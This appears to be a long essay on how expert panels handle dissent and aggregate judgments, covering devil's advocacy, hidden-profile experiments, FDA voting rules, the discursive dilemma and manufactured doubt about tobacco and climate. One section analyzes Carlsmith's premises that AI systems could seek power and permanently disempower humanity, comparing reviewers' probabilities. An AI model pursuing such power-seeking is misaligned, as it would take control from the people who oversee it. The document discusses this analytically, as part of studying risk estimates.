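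Judges' scores are a weak measure of decision quality, because a group that has just rehearsed the objections to its plan may write a more impressive report without having made a better decision. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) used a computerized business game instead, with 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers. Groups that used dialectical inquiry budgeted more for factories and research than the other groups. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of better long-term planning, but spending more on these things isn't necessarily wiser. There were also only four student groups and two groups of managers per method, so a single unusual group could have affected the result.

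Their finding on satisfaction reversed the earlier one. Members were happier with both forms of conflict than with consensus, and found the debates exhilarating. People's dislike of structured conflict may therefore depend heavily on the task. Chanin and Simko also doubted that many people in a real company would agree to contradict a plan completely. They suggested that the two subgroups swap plans before the debate, so that each argues for the other's plan.

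In a 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments on devil's advocacy, Charles Schwenk found that individuals who encountered a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who didn't, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). This evidence is useful, but a person who considers a critique alone doesn't have to answer it in front of colleagues. Valacich and Schwenk studied groups in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* and found that those with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and made better choices.

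Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favor devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. This may be because the participants in the experiments were mostly students without a leader, while those in the field were practicing managers whose leaders took part. The difference might also be due to which cases get written up, since a company whose planning exercise failed has little reason to publicize it.

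Neither method always works. In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), online groups using dialectical inquiry made no better decisions than those using a consensus method, although they thought they had evaluated the problem in more depth. A panel's sense that it was thorough is therefore a poor guide to whether the method helped.

### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

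The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued since the 1980s that a dissenting minority makes other people think more openly and consider options that neither side had proposed, so the minority can be useful even when it is wrong. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger, even a mistaken one, frees the others from that power.

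If this is right, whether an assigned critic has the same effect as a sincere one matters a great deal to a committee. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested this. Each participant exchanged arguments with other people about how much compensation to award in a case, though the experimenters had written the other people's arguments in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others also favored a low amount. Another person, B, either agreed or argued for a high amount. In some sessions the high amount was B's own opinion, and in others the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's arguments were the same. Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and coders separated their own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

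The devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more support for the view they already held. A follow-up experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions instead of their thoughts. It also varied whether participants knew that the devil's advocate held the assigned view, knew that they rejected it, or didn't know their opinion. Authentic dissent, by someone who believed the minority view, was more effective than all three versions of the devil's advocate. Being assigned to make an argument apparently weakened its effect on listeners, even when the critic believed it. Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

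This is consistent with the experiments that favor devil's advocacy. Schweiger and colleagues compared groups that had an assigned critic with groups that had none, whereas Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with sincere ones. An assigned critic can therefore be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one.

Working people seem to respond similarly. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey formed three-person groups from 201 employees and managers of businesses and public organizations. In some groups all three members favored the same option, and in others they split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups usually look for information that supports the option they already favor, and real disagreement prevented this better than devil's advocacy did. However, the experiment measured what information people looked for, and a balanced search can still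 lead to a bad decision.

Authentic and contrived dissent may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied how groups kept putting money into losing options. Groups did this less when their members really disagreed and they also had a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role made it easier for the real dissenters to speak. But giving up on a losing option isn't always rational, so less persistence is not automatically an improvement.

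Moore and MacKenzie, who want government advisers to disagree openly, think that even disagreement for its own sake can help people explore rival positions. Nemeth's results suggest that such disagreement would help less than they hope, and that a panel should invite a real opponent if one exists. Often there isn't one. In the 1960s, for example, the organizer of a panel on stomach ulcers would have had trouble finding a gastroenterologist who believed in the bacterial theory, though an assigned critic might still have asked which stain Palmer had used.

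### Assigned dissent among language models

In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) tested assigned dissent in groups of five copies of the same language model. Each group first discussed a false claim as if it were true, for instance that eating only lemons cures every cancer. After four turns the group received a correction, and Arman recorded whether it then rejected the claim. In some runs, when the copies' answers became too similar, the group received a message that it was agreeing too quickly and that each copy had to name a flaw in the consensus. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, these messages raised the share of groups that rejected the claim from 43.9% to 61.6%, with 310 runs in each condition. Messages sent at random moments worked about as well. Permanent roles, such as skeptic or synthesizer, lowered the share to 35.8%.

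With Google's gemini-2.5-flash, the messages made no difference (27.1% without them and 26.1% with them). The copies gave more varied answers, but these were mostly new arguments for the same false claim. One response credited the lemons' alkalinity and another their acidity. In a sample of responses that followed the messages, 94% gave new arguments for the false claim, compared with 24% for gpt-4o-mini. Similarly, people in Nemeth's experiment who met a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their own view. Arman tested only these two models, both well behind the best available by then, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. The lemon discussion is still a useful warning against judging a group by the variety of its arguments, which may all support the same mistake.

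### Facts that only one member knows

A panel brings together people who know different things, but this helps only if they share what they know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus designed a task, now called a hidden profile, to test whether groups do this. The facts that everybody knows favor one option, but the complete set of facts favors another, and no member can tell this from their own facts alone.

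Suppose three doctors have to choose between two drugs, and every advantage counts equally.

| | Advantages of drug A | Advantages of drug B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana knows | fewer side effects | comes as a pill; easy to store | B |
| Eli knows | safe for children | comes as a pill; easy to store | B |
| Farah knows | costs less | comes as a pill; easy to store | B |
| All three together know | fewer side effects; safe for children; costs less | comes as a pill; easy to store | A |

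Each doctor knows two advantages of drug B and one of drug A, so all three favor B before they meet. If they voted immediately, they would unanimously choose the wrong drug, even though nobody had copied anyone else or given in to pressure.

Discussion ought to correct this, but it is unlikely to. If each doctor has an even chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know will come up 87.5% of the time, and a fact that only one knows 50% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already favor, and here the facts that only one doctor knows all count against that option. Many groups never get to discussing the facts, because they compare preferences first and settle on the most popular option.

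In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did so when the facts formed a hidden profile. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information.

Disagreement, if anything, worsened the decisions of four-person groups in a study by Stasser and Titus, who had expected it to help. In some groups, the facts led all four members to favor the same inferior option. In others, two members favored one inferior option and two favored another. The divided groups found the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the united groups.

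A 2002 experiment by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues seemed to show that dissent helps. They had groups of three choose among three options. None of the groups that began in agreement found the best option, compared with 5% of those split two to one and half of those whose members each favored a different option. But if three people each favor a different one of three options, one of them must already favor the best. That person, rather than the disagreement, may have made the difference.

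Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this problem by adding a fourth option. They had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates, one of whom was better than the other three, who were equally attractive. This meant that all the members of a group could disagree with each other and all be wrong. Groups that began by agreeing on an inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began by disagreeing found the best candidate significantly more often, even when nobody had favored that candidate at the start, and they did better still when somebody had. A single dissenter helped as much as three different opinions did. The benefit came mostly from more intense discussion, and partly from a less biased choice of facts to discuss.

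This is the clearest experimental evidence that dissent itself can help a small group, because even mistaken dissenters improved the result. It is a reason to value the two ecologists on the imaginary bee panel even if they are wrong about the wildflowers. But Stasser and Titus's fully informed groups succeeded 83% of the time, which suggests a more direct remedy. A panel could ask its members to write down the relevant facts they know and share them before anyone states a preference. Disagreement would then serve less to bring out facts and more to test how members interpret them.

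### How the FDA's committees vote

The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts for advice on drugs and medical devices that are hard to judge. Until mid-2007, committee members voted aloud in turn and explained their votes as they went, so later voters knew what earlier ones thought. On August 1, 2007, the committees switched to voting simultaneously, usually by pressing buttons, and members gave their reasons only after the result. The agency wanted to stop members from following whoever voted first.

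*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* analyzes transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, which included 1,091 votes. About 45% of votes were unanimous under the old rule and 26% under the new one. Adjusting for differences in the products, questions and committee members gives a smaller estimated fall, from 44.5% to about 32%.

The researchers think a change in the discussion before the vote mattered more than the obvious explanation, that late voters had been copying early ones. Members who won't hear everybody's opinion during the vote have more reason to ask for it beforehand. The share of questions that mentioned a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and the quieter members did more of the talking.

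To measure how broad each discussion was, the researchers used a program that represents words as points in space, with words of similar meaning close together. They calculated how widely the words from each meeting were spread. The spread increased after the switch, and in their statistical model this increase accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity. The measure is ingenious but crude, since a meeting where people wandered off the subject would also get a high score.

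The researchers also looked at what later happened to drugs that the committees had recommended and the FDA had approved. A boxed warning is the FDA's strongest safety warning.

| Later event | Voted on in turn | Voted on simultaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning, for drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
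| Stronger boxed warning, for drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter. But there has been less time for the dangers of newer drugs to emerge. In an analysis that allows for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings is statistically significant. The estimated change in stronger warnings is an increase, though it is too imprecise to mean much.

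Every committee switched on the same day, so the study has no control group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest around that time, and in September 2007 Congress gave it new powers over the safety of drugs already on sale. Unanimity still fell and discussions were still broader when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the switch. The study is therefore good evidence that a voting rule can change how experts discuss and vote, but weaker evidence that the switch made medicines safer.

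The change also affects how much weight a unanimous vote deserves. The FDA follows 97.4% of its committees' unanimous recommendations, compared with 81.8% of majority ones. Dellsén's suspicion of unanimity seems justified here, because if some of the unanimity under the old rule came from the order of voting or from incomplete discussions, the agency was giving it too much weight.

Even when members raise the right objection, the others may not act on it. One committee reviewed the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device, using trials that followed patients for two years. Some members warned that this was too short to reveal later complications. The device reached the market, where complications often appeared after about ten years of use, and nearly 40% of patients chose to have it removed.

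### From students to experts

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students, but experiments with managers and employees gave broadly similar results on decision quality and the search for information. The main difficulty in applying the results to experts is probably that the tasks differ from expert work. In a hidden profile, every fact is true, everyone can see which option it favors, and the right answer becomes fairly clear once all the facts are out. Some expert questions are like this. If one member of a drug committee knows that a trial left out patients with kidney disease, the others will understand why it matters as soon as they hear it.

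But experts often disagree after reading the same studies. The geneticists of 1956 disagreed about how to calculate the effects of radiation, and none of them had a fact the others lacked that would have settled the question. Dissent might still have helped them by exposing a weak assumption, as Longino would expect, but the hidden profile experiments don't test this. Nemeth's experiments come closer to testing it, since they measure the range and quality of people's ideas. But more ideas don't help a panel that can't tell which are good.

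The other large difference between laboratory experiments and real panels is feedback. The researcher in a laboratory knows which candidate is best and can tell whether dissent helped. A panel that estimates the risk of a rare disaster may never find out whether it was right, so it can't learn whose objections are worth hearing or whether its devil's advocate helps. Even the FDA gets only partial feedback, because it may learn years later that it approved a dangerous drug but rarely learns that it rejected a good one.

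Experts also have reputations to protect. A professor who has defended a theory for twenty years may lose a great deal by changing sides, unlike a student in a one-hour experiment. This could make experts' dissent more sincere, and so more stimulating for others, but also harder to resolve. Concern for their reputations might also make experts reluctant to admit what they don't know, although familiarity with one another seems to help. Discussions on the FDA's committees covered more ground when members had served together before, an advantage that strangers in a laboratory lack.

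Moore and MacKenzie suggest that governments could hold tribunals in which rival experts question each other in front of specialists from their own and other fields. The experiments support bringing in people who sincerely disagree and having them question each other. But opening with each side's conclusion would encourage the experts to mention only the facts that supported their own side. A tribunal would probably work better if both sides first had to disclose their evidence, including whatever counted against them.

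## Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

A panel can share all its evidence, debate it openly and still have no clear view as a group. Suppose a government asks three experts whether banning a pesticide would help wild bees. They agree that a ban would help if and only if two things are true: the pesticide harms bees at the doses found on farms, and farmers would replace it with something safer.

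| | The pesticide harms bees | Farmers would switch to something safer | A ban would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views contradict each other, even though each expert's own views are consistent. Under the premise-based procedure, the panel votes on each reason and derives its conclusion from the results, so it advises that a ban would help. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each expert draws a conclusion and the panel votes only on those conclusions, so the same experts with the same views advise that a ban wouldn't help.

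*Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit 2001) gave the problem its name. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had described how it arises in courts in 1986. A majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract and a different majority may find that the defendant broke it, while only a minority find the defendant liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1922 and 1952.

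Pettit calls it a dilemma because both procedures have a drawback. If the bee panel votes on the conclusion, it can't explain its advice, since most members think the pesticide is harmful and most think farmers would find something safer. If it votes on the premises, it gives advice that two of its three members reject, although the members could still jointly accept that advice as the panel's view. Pettit prefers the premise-based procedure for public decisions, where people should be able to hold a group to its reasons.

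### No voting rule avoids the problem

In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that a cleverer voting rule wouldn't help. As List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, explains, the theorem applies to any group of three or more that has to decide several logically connected claims, such as two premises, a conclusion and the link between them. No procedure can satisfy all five of these conditions:

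| Condition | How a panel could give it up |
|---|---|
| The procedure works for every combination of consistent individual views | Discuss the question until the members' views line up |
| It decides every claim by the same rule, using only the votes on that claim | Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion |
| It counts all members equally | Let one member decide everything |
| It gives a verdict on every claim | Require a large majority, and leave other claims open |
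| Its verdicts are consistent with each other | Publish contradictory verdicts |

The bee panel shows why the conditions clash. Each premise has two votes in favor, and the conclusion has two votes against. If two votes are enough to settle a claim, the panel accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. If two votes aren't enough and the panel still has to decide, the lone member must win each time, so the panel rejects both premises and accepts the conclusion. Either way, the panel contradicts the one claim all three experts accept, that a ban helps exactly when both premises are true.

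In the conclusion-based procedure, the panel doesn't vote on the premises. It decides only one claim, so it can't contradict itself. But contradictions become possible again if a minister asks for the panel's reasons, or asks it next month about a related policy.

Discussion can help even if it doesn't produce agreement. The majority's views will be consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, on every claim, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose own views are consistent. If Lena came to think that farmers would not find anything safer, the order Ruth, Omar, Lena would work, and the panel would adopt Omar's views. List warns that discussion won't always produce such an order, depending on how far apart the members start.

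Requiring a large majority is the most cautious option. If the bee panel required more than two thirds for any verdict on the premises or the conclusion, it could never contradict itself, but it would leave all three questions open. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did something similar when it left the melting ice sheets out of its projection, which left its readers worse off.

### Which vote is more often right?

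In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) asked whether a group is more likely to reach the truth by voting on the premises or on the conclusion. They applied Condorcet's jury theorem to each premise and assumed that a member who is right about one is no more likely to be right about the other.

Suppose a group has 101 members who are each right about a premise 60% of the time, and both premises are true. The majority is right about any one premise about 98% of the time, so it is right about both about 96% of the time. But individual members accept the conclusion only if they accept both premises, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Most members therefore usually vote against the conclusion, and a vote on the conclusion is right only about 0.2% of the time.

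Adding members would make this worse, but having more reliable ones would help. Once each member is right about any given premise more than about 71% of the time, each one's chance of accepting both true premises rises above one half. This threshold rises with the number of premises, to about 84% for four and 89% for six.

*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that a premise-based vote accepts every conclusion that a conclusion-based vote accepts, because a majority that accepts the conclusion must also accept each premise. But a premise-based vote can accept a conclusion that a conclusion-based vote rejects, as the bee panel shows.

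This reluctance to say yes can be an advantage in a small panel. With three members who are each right 60% of the time, Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas give these chances of a correct answer:

| What is true | Premise-based vote | Conclusion-based vote |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 42% | 30% |
| Only one premise | 77% | 85% |
| Neither premise | 88% | 93% |
| Average, if all four combinations are equally likely | 71% | 73% |

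The conclusion is false in three of the four combinations, so a panel that tends to say no is usually right, but often for the wrong reasons. Suppose the pesticide is harmless and farmers would switch to something safer. An expert who gets both points wrong will still correctly say that a ban wouldn't help.

In a shorter version of their paper, *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz explain that such lucky mistakes are more common when the panel is small, its members are less reliable and the premises are seldom true. The conclusion-based procedure can then do better overall. But with 101 members and all four combinations equally likely, the premise-based procedure is right about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for the conclusion-based procedure.

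The premise-based procedure is always more likely to be right for the right reasons, which means making no mistake on the way to the conclusion. In the three-member panel, majority votes on the two premises are both right 42% of the time. A conclusion-based vote is right for the right reasons only if most members are each right about both premises, which happens 30% of the time. This matters to anyone who will use the panel's reasons again. If the panel is right about the ban only because it is wrong about the pesticide, it may give bad advice about the next pesticide.

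List argues against comparing procedures by a single figure. A medical test that always comes back negative will nearly always be right about a rare disease, but it is useless. In the bee panel, three experts who said no without reading anything would be right 75% of the time, more often than either procedure. It is more informative to look separately at how often a panel misses a true conclusion and how often it accepts a false one, and then to ask which mistake would do more damage.

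List also describes cases in which the conclusion-based procedure is clearly better. Imagine nine engineers deciding whether a space shuttle is safe to launch. Seven think something is wrong with it, but three blame a seal, two a fuel line and two the heat shield. A majority clears each part, so a premise-based panel would declare the shuttle safe. Experts can sometimes tell that something is wrong before they can tell what it is, and then they should vote on the conclusion.

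So a panel should vote on the questions its members are better at answering. This is sound advice for a committee that can check its past answers, but a panel on a new kind of risk may not know whether its members are better at judging the reasons or the conclusion.

### Who chooses the premises?

The result of the premise-based procedure also depends on how finely the panel divides the question. Suppose Ruth thinks the pesticide kills bees outright, Omar thinks it only leaves them with fewer offspring, and Lena thinks it does neither. If the panel votes on the two kinds of harm separately, it rejects each by two votes to one. It then finds no harm and advises that a ban wouldn't help, although if it had voted on whether the pesticide harms bees at all, it would have said yes by two votes to one. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an abstract example of the same instability and leave open how serious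 it is.

The choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion seems to pose a fairly serious problem for real panels, because whoever writes the agenda may be able to choose the answer. A panel could reduce this risk by agreeing on its list of premises before anyone knows how the others will vote.

Members can also vote dishonestly. If Omar expects both premises to pass, he can stop the panel from recommending a ban by voting that the pesticide is harmless, even though he doesn't believe it. He would gain nothing by lying in a vote on the conclusion. If members had to sign their votes and publish their reasons, he would at least have to defend the claim to other bee experts.

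### How often does it happen?

List gives two theoretical estimates of how often the two procedures disagree on a question with two premises. If every member is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views, the procedures disagree in about 25% of large panels. Each premise wins a majority half the time, so both win a quarter of the time. The conclusion almost always loses, because only about a quarter of the members accept it. If every possible spread of opinion is equally likely instead, the procedures disagree 12.5% of the time.

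Real experts don't choose their views at random, and the chance that the two procedures disagree depends heavily on those views. If each member independently has, say, a 60% chance of accepting each premise, disagreement becomes almost certain as the panel grows. The chance almost disappears if most experts are likely to reject one of the premises.

Panels that must agree on numbers also face this problem. Claussen and Røisland (2010), in *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy*, studied boards that set interest rates. Suppose inflation is at its 2% target, and a board's nine members agree that the interest rate should be the sum of 2%, the neutral real rate (the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy), and half the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level.

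| | Output above normal | Neutral real rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three members | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Middle three | 0% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Last three | 0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Majority | 0% | 2.0% | 4.5% |

The board gets a rate of 4.5% if it votes on the rate directly, but 4.0% if it votes on the two inputs and applies the rule. Only three of the nine members want 4.0%. (Claussen and Røisland's table gives the middle three a rate of 5%, which doesn't fit the rule, but the majority result is the same.)

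In Claussen and Røisland's simulations of boards that disagreed about two kinds of economic shock, voting on the reasons and voting on the conclusion gave different interest rates in more than two thirds of meetings. That figure includes differences of any size, and many would probably vanish if a board moved rates only in steps of a quarter of a point. On average, the two procedures did equally well in these meetings.

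Whether members voted on the premise or directly on the interest rate mattered more when they disagreed about how the economy works. If they disagreed about how strongly inflation responds to economic activity, voting on the premise generally led to better policy. If they disagreed about how strongly interest rates affect spending, voting on the premise also did, unless the members were overconfident. Overconfident members want to react too sharply to shocks, and a direct vote on the rate softens the reaction.

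A mismatch between the reasons and the conclusion can also confuse the public. The Bank of England's committee published a collective forecast while its members voted individually on the rate, so the forecast might not support the decision. Claussen and Røisland note that the US Federal Reserve instead published all its members' forecasts. This doesn't remove the disagreement, but it avoids the need for a collective forecast that matches the vote.

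Expert reports usually contain many more than three claims. In *Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups*, Kopecky and Betz (2024) simulated panels of 51 members who voted on 20 claims linked by arguments. Every member was consistent and accepted all the arguments as valid, but the evidence still allowed many different views.

Diversity here means the chance that two panel members picked at random belonged to different camps. The majority's views were consistent in 95% of panels in the least diverse quarter of the scale, but in only 29% in the most diverse quarter. More arguments didn't reliably improve consistency, and sometimes reduced it in diverse panels.

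Highly polarized panels reached consistent majority views much more often, in 79% of cases. When a panel splits into two camps, the larger one tends to win most votes, and its members hold similar, consistent views, though those views may be wrong. In a panel with many small camps, each vote may produce a different majority.

This doesn't undermine Tucker's and Miller's preference for varied experts. If varied experts nearly all agree, their majority views will be consistent, and their variety still counts in favor of the conclusion. The problem comes when they disagree and someone has to write a single report. Kopecky and Betz suggest that such a panel could issue several internally consistent sets of recommendations, or make only claims on which the majority view is consistent. The panel members they simulated couldn't abstain or change their minds, so a real panel with time to talk might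 do better.

### Averaging probabilities

Replacing yes and no with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a conclusion requires two independent premises. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each expert multiplies the two figures and gives the conclusion a probability of 0.09, so their average is also 0.09. But if the panel averages their estimates for each premise first, it gets 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25.

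Both experts are confident that at least one premise is false, but they disagree about which. Averaging the premises discards that agreement, much as voting on the shuttle's parts discarded the engineers' agreement that it was unsafe. But if each expert is mistaken about one premise, 0.25 might be the better estimate.

Averaging the conclusions can also give the higher result. If one expert gives both premises 0.9 and the other gives both 0.1, averaging the conclusions gives 0.41, while averaging each premise and multiplying still gives 0.25. In general, the average conclusion minus the product of the average premises equals the covariance of the experts' estimates of the two premises. The covariance is positive when experts who rate one premise highly also tend to rate the other highly, and negative when they tend to rate the other low.

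### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's well-known argument about AI risk, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), has this structure. It divides the case for concern into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all six are true.

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects the reviews requested by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked. Nine reviewers gave a figure for every premise. In 2023 the company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to assess the argument. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

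| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Nine reviewers, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 65% | 58% |
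| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage (over $1 trillion) | 65% | 63% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Final estimate | 5% | 3.5% | 1% |

Multiplying the nine reviewers' median probabilities for the premises gives a risk of about 10%, nearly three times their median final estimate of 3.5%. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives only a fifth of their median final estimate. Using averages reverses the result for the reviewers. Their average probabilities multiply to about 6%, while their average final estimate is about 14%, because two reviewers gave very high figures. A report could therefore give any of these four figures as the reviewers' estimate of the risk.

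A yes-or-no vote on the premises would be worse. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave each of the six premises a probability of at least 65%, so he would presumably have voted yes on all of them, but he gave the whole story only 30%. Small doubts about each step add up in a long argument, and a yes vote doesn't record them.

Another difficulty is that the premises depend on each other. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the reviewers, gave the third premise a probability of 0.1%. He then had to estimate the fourth premise assuming the third was true, and he chose 30%. A simple average gives that 30% the same weight as an estimate from someone who thinks the third premise is likely.

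A panel could fix this by weighting each person's estimate for a premise by the probability that person gives to all the earlier premises being true together. Multiplying the weighted averages then gives exactly the average of everyone's six-premise products, which is about 11% for these reviewers. But the two highest products account for almost three quarters of that figure, so it describes the group's typical opinion poorly.

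Some of the mismatch may come from how people estimate the probabilities. Critics of arguments like Carlsmith's warn of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people don't fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, or avoid probabilities close to 100%, so the product comes out too low. The reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo shared this worry. His six figures multiply to about 44%, but his final estimate was 65%. Carlsmith agreed, in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that the danger was real, but replied that without separate premises people may overlook how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, which is a useful check because an estimate that changes a lot when someone merges two premises probably isn't very reliable.

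In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%. AI has advanced so much since these estimates that the figures, particularly those for the first premise, are out of date.

The separate premises remain useful because they show where people disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Thorstad mainly doubted the third, and he explains why in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many goals, but denies that the system would therefore seek enough power to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Someone who wants to change his mind would have to answer that argument, which they couldn't learn from a pooled figure of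 3.5% or 14%.

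## When dissent harms inquiry

Publishing the reasons for a disagreement helps only if both sides want to settle it. In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed on a plan to prolong the disagreement over whether smoking causes cancer. A year earlier *Reader's Digest*, the world's most widely circulated publication, had run an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Researchers then showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer, and national newspapers reported the finding.

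The tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and decided to counter scientific findings with research of their own. In 1954 they chose a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run their new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Officially the committee supported research on tobacco and health, but it mainly found, funded and promoted studies that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. This is manufactured dissent, which people produce or amplify to delay acceptance of a finding rather than to test it.

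*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner 2018) summarizes the tobacco industry's record, which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway pieced together from documents released in lawsuits in the 1990s. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized favorable studies and questioned the others. The industry also supported sound research on other causes of cancer. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, which was useful to companies that wanted to blame something other than cigarettes.

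In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller dates the dissent about smoking from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s. It is hard to say how much this campaign delayed regulation. Regulation might have been slow anyway, because smoking was part of everyday life, even for doctors and legislators, and tobacco companies gave a lot of money to politicians.

### The hockey stick

Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* that opponents of climate science used similar methods. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures since 1400, which became known as the hockey stick because of the steep rise at its end. In 2003 Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, argued that the graph rested on bad data, but they had used an incorrect version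 of the data. In 2005 they argued that the shape came from how Mann's team had centered its tree-ring measurements. Biddle and Leuschner reply that the two critics had discarded the warming pattern as if it were noise. Their account relies heavily on a memoir by Mann, who was not neutral, but they also cite a separate 2007 analysis.

Senator James Inhofe used the first paper to oppose a 2003 bill that would have created a trading system for greenhouse gas emissions. The Senate rejected the bill, though it might have done so without the paper. In June 2005 Joe Barton, who headed the House energy committee, sent letters to Mann and several others. He demanded that Mann disclose his funding sources and computer code and give a detailed account of his work for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In a later review, the National Academy of Sciences expressed high confidence that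 the planet was at its warmest in 400 years, and less confidence about temperatures before 1600.

Biddle and Leuschner report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted the IPCC's 2007 report. The institute's director said that competition among ideas was essential to scientific progress. Biddle and Leuschner don't think such money has directly distorted much climate research, because most of that research takes place in universities and government laboratories. They are more worried about the privately funded network of think tanks that spreads the few contrary studies.

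### Harm to inquiry and harm to policy

A campaign of dissent harms policy when it delays a law or misleads smokers, and it harms inquiry when it makes research slower or worse. Nash complains that philosophers have concentrated on harm to inquiry and neglected what dissent does to non-experts.

Dissent harms inquiry most clearly by wasting scientists' effort. Mann wrote that Barton's letters were "a major time sink" and forced him to get legal advice. Other climate scientists have had to answer the same objections repeatedly, sometimes before Congress. Longino's norm that scientists must take up criticism can make this worse because, as Miller points out, it is unclear who decides when they may stop replying.

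Researchers may also become afraid. In a 2010 letter in the journal *Science*, 250 scientists protested against threats to prosecute their colleagues. That year Virginia's attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, was investigating Mann's research for possible fraud. The American Association of University Professors warned him that scientists might avoid new methods if using them could lead to accusations of fraud.

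The wasted time is well documented, but the evidence that fear has changed what scientists conclude is mostly anecdotal. Several studies found that IPCC reports had underestimated carbon dioxide emissions and sea-level rise. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues suggest that the scientists who wrote the reports may have feared being called alarmist, and one scientist told Oreskes and Conway that cautious estimates made her feel more "secure". But scientists are also trained to worry more about false alarms than about missed effects. And Dang says the IPCC left melting ice sheets out of its sea-level projection because its scientists couldn't agree about them.

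### Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

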